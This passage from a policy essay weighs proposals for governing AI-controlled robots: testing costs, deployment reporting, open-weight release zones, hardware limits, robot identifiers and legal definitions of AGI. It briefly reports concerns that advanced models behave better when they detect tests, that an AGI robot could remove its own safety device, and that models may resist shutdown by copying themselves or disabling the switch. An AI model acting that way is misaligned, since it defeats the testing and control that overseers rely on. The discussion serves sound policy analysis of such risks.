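or $7,500 if a supervisor costs $30 an hour. Testing 20 chores would cost $150,000, and repeating the tests for a new model every month would cost $1.8 million a year, before paying for the robots or the kitchens. A large company could afford this. A start-up might not, and somebody who publishes a free model almost certainly wouldn't pay it. Perlo and colleagues want requirements to vary with risk, which would keep costs down for simple robots, but a general-purpose robot would belong in the most expensive category.

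Researchers have begun to develop the tests. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) proposes measuring whether a robot stays within its rules, recovers from failures, keeps records that others can check, remains safe after upgrades and lets people override it. For an AGI robot, such a test would be more informative than measuring how hard its arm presses. However, Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to recognise when they are in a simulation, and these models might behave better there than in a real home. Testing in real rooms makes this less likely, but it costs more and can't include the most dangerous situations.

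Perlo and colleagues ask whether robots should be allowed to build other robots, and whether a country that develops embodied AGI should share it with the rest of the world, but they don't answer either question.

### Why the rules may come too late

Liu argues that the biggest risk is that robots will spread faster than governments can respond. He divides the delay into three parts: the time governments take to see where robots are working and what they have changed, then to act on what they see, and then to get help to the workers and regions that have lost out. He counts a government as having acted only when it changes a legal duty, opens a formal review, or pays for something, so announcing a consultation doesn't count.

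His remedies follow the same sequence. Large users and suppliers of robots would regularly report which systems they run, where, for how many hours and on which tasks, and how workers' hours changed. Model developers, robot makers, installers and users would each have duties that match what they control, such as reporting incidents. When the reported figures crossed a set threshold, workers would get advance notice of changes and employers would help pay for retraining. Funds set up beforehand, perhaps paid for by a charge on robot deployments, would then support wages and retraining in the industries most affected.

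Liu illustrates this with a warehouse operator. A review might begin if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. He presents the numbers as examples without evidence behind them, and they would miss some of the slow change that worries him. If robot hours rose by 15% a year and workers' hours fell by 8%, neither would ever cross its threshold. But after five years, robot hours would be

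1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0

times the original figure, and workers' hours would be

0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66

of theirs, so a third of the work would have gone without a review. A second threshold for changes over several years would fix this.

Liu acknowledges that companies might also manipulate their figures, so he suggests automatic records and outside checks. He would scale the duties to the size of the deployment so that small trials aren't overburdened with paperwork. His reports would help a government notice that one supplier's model was running half of a region's warehouses, which matters for power as well as jobs. They would help much less with a dangerous AGI, since he designed them for changes that build up over months or years.

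### Proposals for open models

None of these proposals does much about people who download a model, alter it and put it in a robot. Researchers who study open AI models in general have suggested more ways to address this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses what developers do before releasing a model, because nobody can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and deferring the release of any model that can't be published safely.

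The most specific scheme is in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which sorts models into three zones:

- Green: the developer publishes the weights, because the risk is acceptable even after somebody removes the safeguards or trains the model for harmful purposes.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example to vetted researchers and outside auditors.
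- Red: the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

Testing the altered versions as well as the original is the important part, because people will certainly alter the model. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards deliberately removed, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI has already done this kind of testing, assessing how well its gpt-oss models withstood tampering before it released them in August 2025.

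Developers might also make the safeguards harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tamper-resistant training as one possible method, but as its title suggests, researchers haven't solved this problem.

Adapting the zones to robots would be difficult. A developer could test its own model by training it on harmful demonstrations, but almost any robot model that can learn to push a plate can also learn to push a person. A red line at that point would ban nearly all of them, including ones that add nothing to what a conventional robot can do. A better threshold might be whether an altered model can carry out long, unfamiliar tasks on a cheap, strong body without further training. Today's models would fall well short of that. Robotics has no agreed threshold like this yet, and somebody would have to decide how often a model could fail and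 still count as dangerous.

Robotics researchers don't usually treat their models as high-risk. A checklist attached to some machine-learning papers includes a question about what safeguards cover the release of models with a high risk of misuse. *Lift, See, Act* (2026), which describes a method for training robots, says the question doesn't apply. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), whose models deal only with a single arm at a table, says the same, but promises that the team will reconsider restricted release if the work extends to more kinds of robot body. Both answers seem reasonable for the research concerned, but it's a problem that each team decides for itself when its answer should change.

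Governments aren't currently filling this gap. The US government runs a voluntary safety review of new AI models, but MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes those with open weights. If so, the government gives less attention to open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse, than to models that a company can withdraw.

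### Limits in the hardware, numbers on the robots

Some proposals would limit a robot's movements independently of its model. *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)* describes Sentinel, a small device that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It would cap speed, acceleration, effort and position, and others could rerun its tests to check that the caps worked. Sentinel is only a prototype. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando, 2026) similarly proposes that a robot's large model suggest actions while a separate part of the system has authority over safety.

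The American robot maker Agility Robotics has learned how much the details of a safety system matter. The third version of its humanoid Digit had only one functional safety system, a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over whenever it lost contact with the controller. The company next put a separate safety computer inside the robot that could intervene if the main control system made a bad decision, as its *Built for the Real World* explains. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that force limits also don't stop a heavy humanoid from falling over.

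Alt and colleagues warn that an AGI robot with skilled hands might remove a safety device from its own body. That is another reason to build limits into the motors instead of adding a separate device.

China is well ahead of the researchers on robot identifiers. In May 2026 it launched a platform that gives each humanoid a code when it leaves the factory and tracks the robot until it is recycled, according to TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026). The code has 29 characters, and more than 28,000 robots already had one when The Next Web published *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The system also logs joint wear, battery condition and the AI's training history. The code covers two-legged humanoids made in China, according to Jiang's *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*. China's proposed ethics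 standard would make the identifier tamper-proof, according to Global Times. Perlo and colleagues suggest a more public system, in which robots would broadcast their identity as drones must in the United States.

In January 2017, members of the European Parliament were already considering a draft that would have required makers to register their robots, fit them with a kill switch and give access to their source code, according to Lidovky.cz's *Roboti musí mít odpovědnost i smrtící tlačítko, navrhují evropští poslanci*. The draft also proposed compulsory insurance and a European robotics agency. Nearly ten years later, the EU has neither a general robot register nor such an agency.

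Rules could also require sellers of powerful robot bodies to check their customers, much as EU law already requires sellers of some explosive ingredients to report suspicious purchases. Neither RAND nor Perlo and colleagues propose this. RAND suggests that manufacturers might have to meet standards before they can sell their robots, but this wouldn't control who buys them. China's export licences come closer to a customer check, but they don't apply to sales inside China.

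### Three robots that hurt someone

The table shows how far the main proposals would help in three hypothetical cases. In the first, a maker follows every rule, but one of its home robots pours boiling water on a child's hand because the model misjudged the scene. In the second, an attacker takes over another robot of the same kind and makes it knock down its owner. In the third, a man builds a robot from a kit, retrains an open model and sends the machine to attack his neighbour.

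| Proposal | The maker's robot errs | An attacker hijacks it | A man builds his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the controller | No | A little | No |
| Human approval for controllers an AI installs | No | Only with a physical lock | No |
| Updates only by wire | No | Partly | No |
| Speed and force limits in hardware | A little | Yes, against blows | Only if he buys limited parts |
| Shutdown and keep-away receivers | Too late | Yes, if the attacker can't disable them | No |
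| Only the functions the job needs | Partly | Partly | No |
| Certification before use | Partly | Partly | No |
| Clear liability | Pays the family | Pays the owner if the maker was at fault | Only if police find him and he can pay |
| Reports on robot use | Not in time | Not in time | No |
| Robot identifiers | Help with a recall | Help to find affected robots | No |
| Tests before weights are published | Only if the maker uses an open model | No | Partly |
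| Checks on buyers of strong parts | No | No | A little |

In the accident with the kettle, a ban on AGI wouldn't help, because a narrow model made the mistake. A ban could make matters worse if a more general model would have recognised the danger. Limits on force would do little because pouring water takes hardly any. Nobody could press a shutdown button before the water landed, and rules on wired updates and approval concern how software reaches the robot, not how well it works. Certification would help if the test included a child near a kettle and the mistake was common enough to show up. The surest protection is to apply the principle of least functionality and prevent the robot from handling boiling water, though it could then no longer make tea for its customers.

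The hijacked robot had passed its tests, but those tests covered only the security flaws known at the time and the original software, which the attacker has since replaced or overridden. An attacker won't obey a ban on AGI or ask for approval, so these rules help only where makers turn them into physical obstacles, such as a processor too weak for AGI or a button that somebody must press before new software runs. A hardware limit still works because the attacker has changed the software, not the motors, but it won't stop the robot from filming. Remote shutdown can work only if the receiver is separate from the software the attacker controls. Identifiers help the maker find other robots with the same flaw, but they don't stop the first attack.

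Most of the proposals fail against a home-built robot because they rely on the maker to comply, and here the maker is the attacker. He leaves out the receiver, the identifier and the force limiter, and he doesn't apply for a certificate or send in reports. The law can punish him afterwards, but it can already do that because assault is a crime.

That leaves the two things he can't easily make himself, a capable model and strong motors. Testing models before publication could keep the most dangerous new ones from him, but not those he has already downloaded or one that somebody steals. Sellers would struggle to tell his order for motors from a hobbyist's, since one humanoid might need only a dozen strong ones. They could more easily notice an order for 6,000, enough for 500 robots. Checks on parts would therefore work better against somebody building hundreds of robots than against a man with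 a grudge who needs only one.

With today's models, his robot is a weak reason for expensive rules. The failure would matter much more with embodied AGI, because one skilled robot might build others without ordering finished joints.

### Can a law define AGI?

A ban on AGI in robot controllers needs a legal test for AGI, and there isn't one. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depended heavily on the surrounding software, so a court could reach different conclusions about whether the same model is AGI, depending on the software used in the test.

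The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, avoids the term. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take any of these steps if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The bill identifies the systems partly by the computing power used to develop them (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Kill Switch Act including performance monitoring requirement*, 2026).

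Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but a test based on it could miss small robot models, as could the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The shutdown duty also works only if the developer still controls the model, and developers don't control downloaded copies. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that capable models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch.

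Even a perfect definition of AGI would leave a loophole in RAND's ban. Many robots already use one model to choose the next step and another to produce the movement. A company could run an AGI on a server, have it send instructions such as "pick up the knife", and put a narrow movement model on the robot. The robot's controller would contain no AGI, even though an AGI would be deciding what the robot did. RAND's limit on wireless signals wouldn't close the loophole if the company's server counted as an authorised source. A rule would have to cover the whole system that directs the robot, wherever each part runs.

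Legislators might do better to regulate abilities that inspectors can measure, such as how much a robot can lift, how fast it moves, how long it runs without help, and how often it completes unfamiliar tasks. China's export rule does this for strength and speed. Makers could still design a robot that stays just under each limit, but inspectors could settle disputes with a scale and a stopwatch. Tests of unfamiliar tasks are harder to standardise, because a task stops being unfamiliar once developers know it will be in the test.

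### Is existing product law enough?

Robots may need few new rules, since product law already provides for recalls and lawsuits, and Vermeer and colleagues trust existing security practice except in the worst cases. Perlo and colleagues also consider whether the market could keep robots safe, since a company with the safest robots might win more customers, just as Apple has used privacy to help sell its phones. But they worry that competition would instead push companies to release robots early.

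For the robots of 2026, the case for relying on existing law is fairly strong. Better enforcement of basic security would probably prevent more harm than banning AGI, which no robot has. New rules that required a year-long approval would also delay robots that could lift patients or help disabled people live at home, and the fixed costs of compliance would hurt small companies most.

Existing standards, though, treat safety mainly as preventing forceful collisions, whereas most useful chores require contact, as Alt and colleagues explain. Unlike a self-driving car, which should touch nothing, a robot that dresses somebody has to touch them the whole time, and a normally safe amount of force can still hurt in the wrong place. China may fill part of this gap first. Alongside its ethics standard, the industry ministry has asked for comments on eight other mandatory standards, including ones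 for electrical and mechanical safety, according to Mediafax's *China vrea să împiedice oamenii să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi*.

Liability also works badly for very large disasters. If a company worth $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay for at most a fifth, so the threat of being sued would give it too little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer might not be able to cover such a loss either. The threat of a lawsuit also would not deter a misaligned AGI. It therefore makes sense to require checks before the most capable robots are released or sold, even though checks cost more than waiting for an accident. However, it is hard to identify those robots before one causes an accident.
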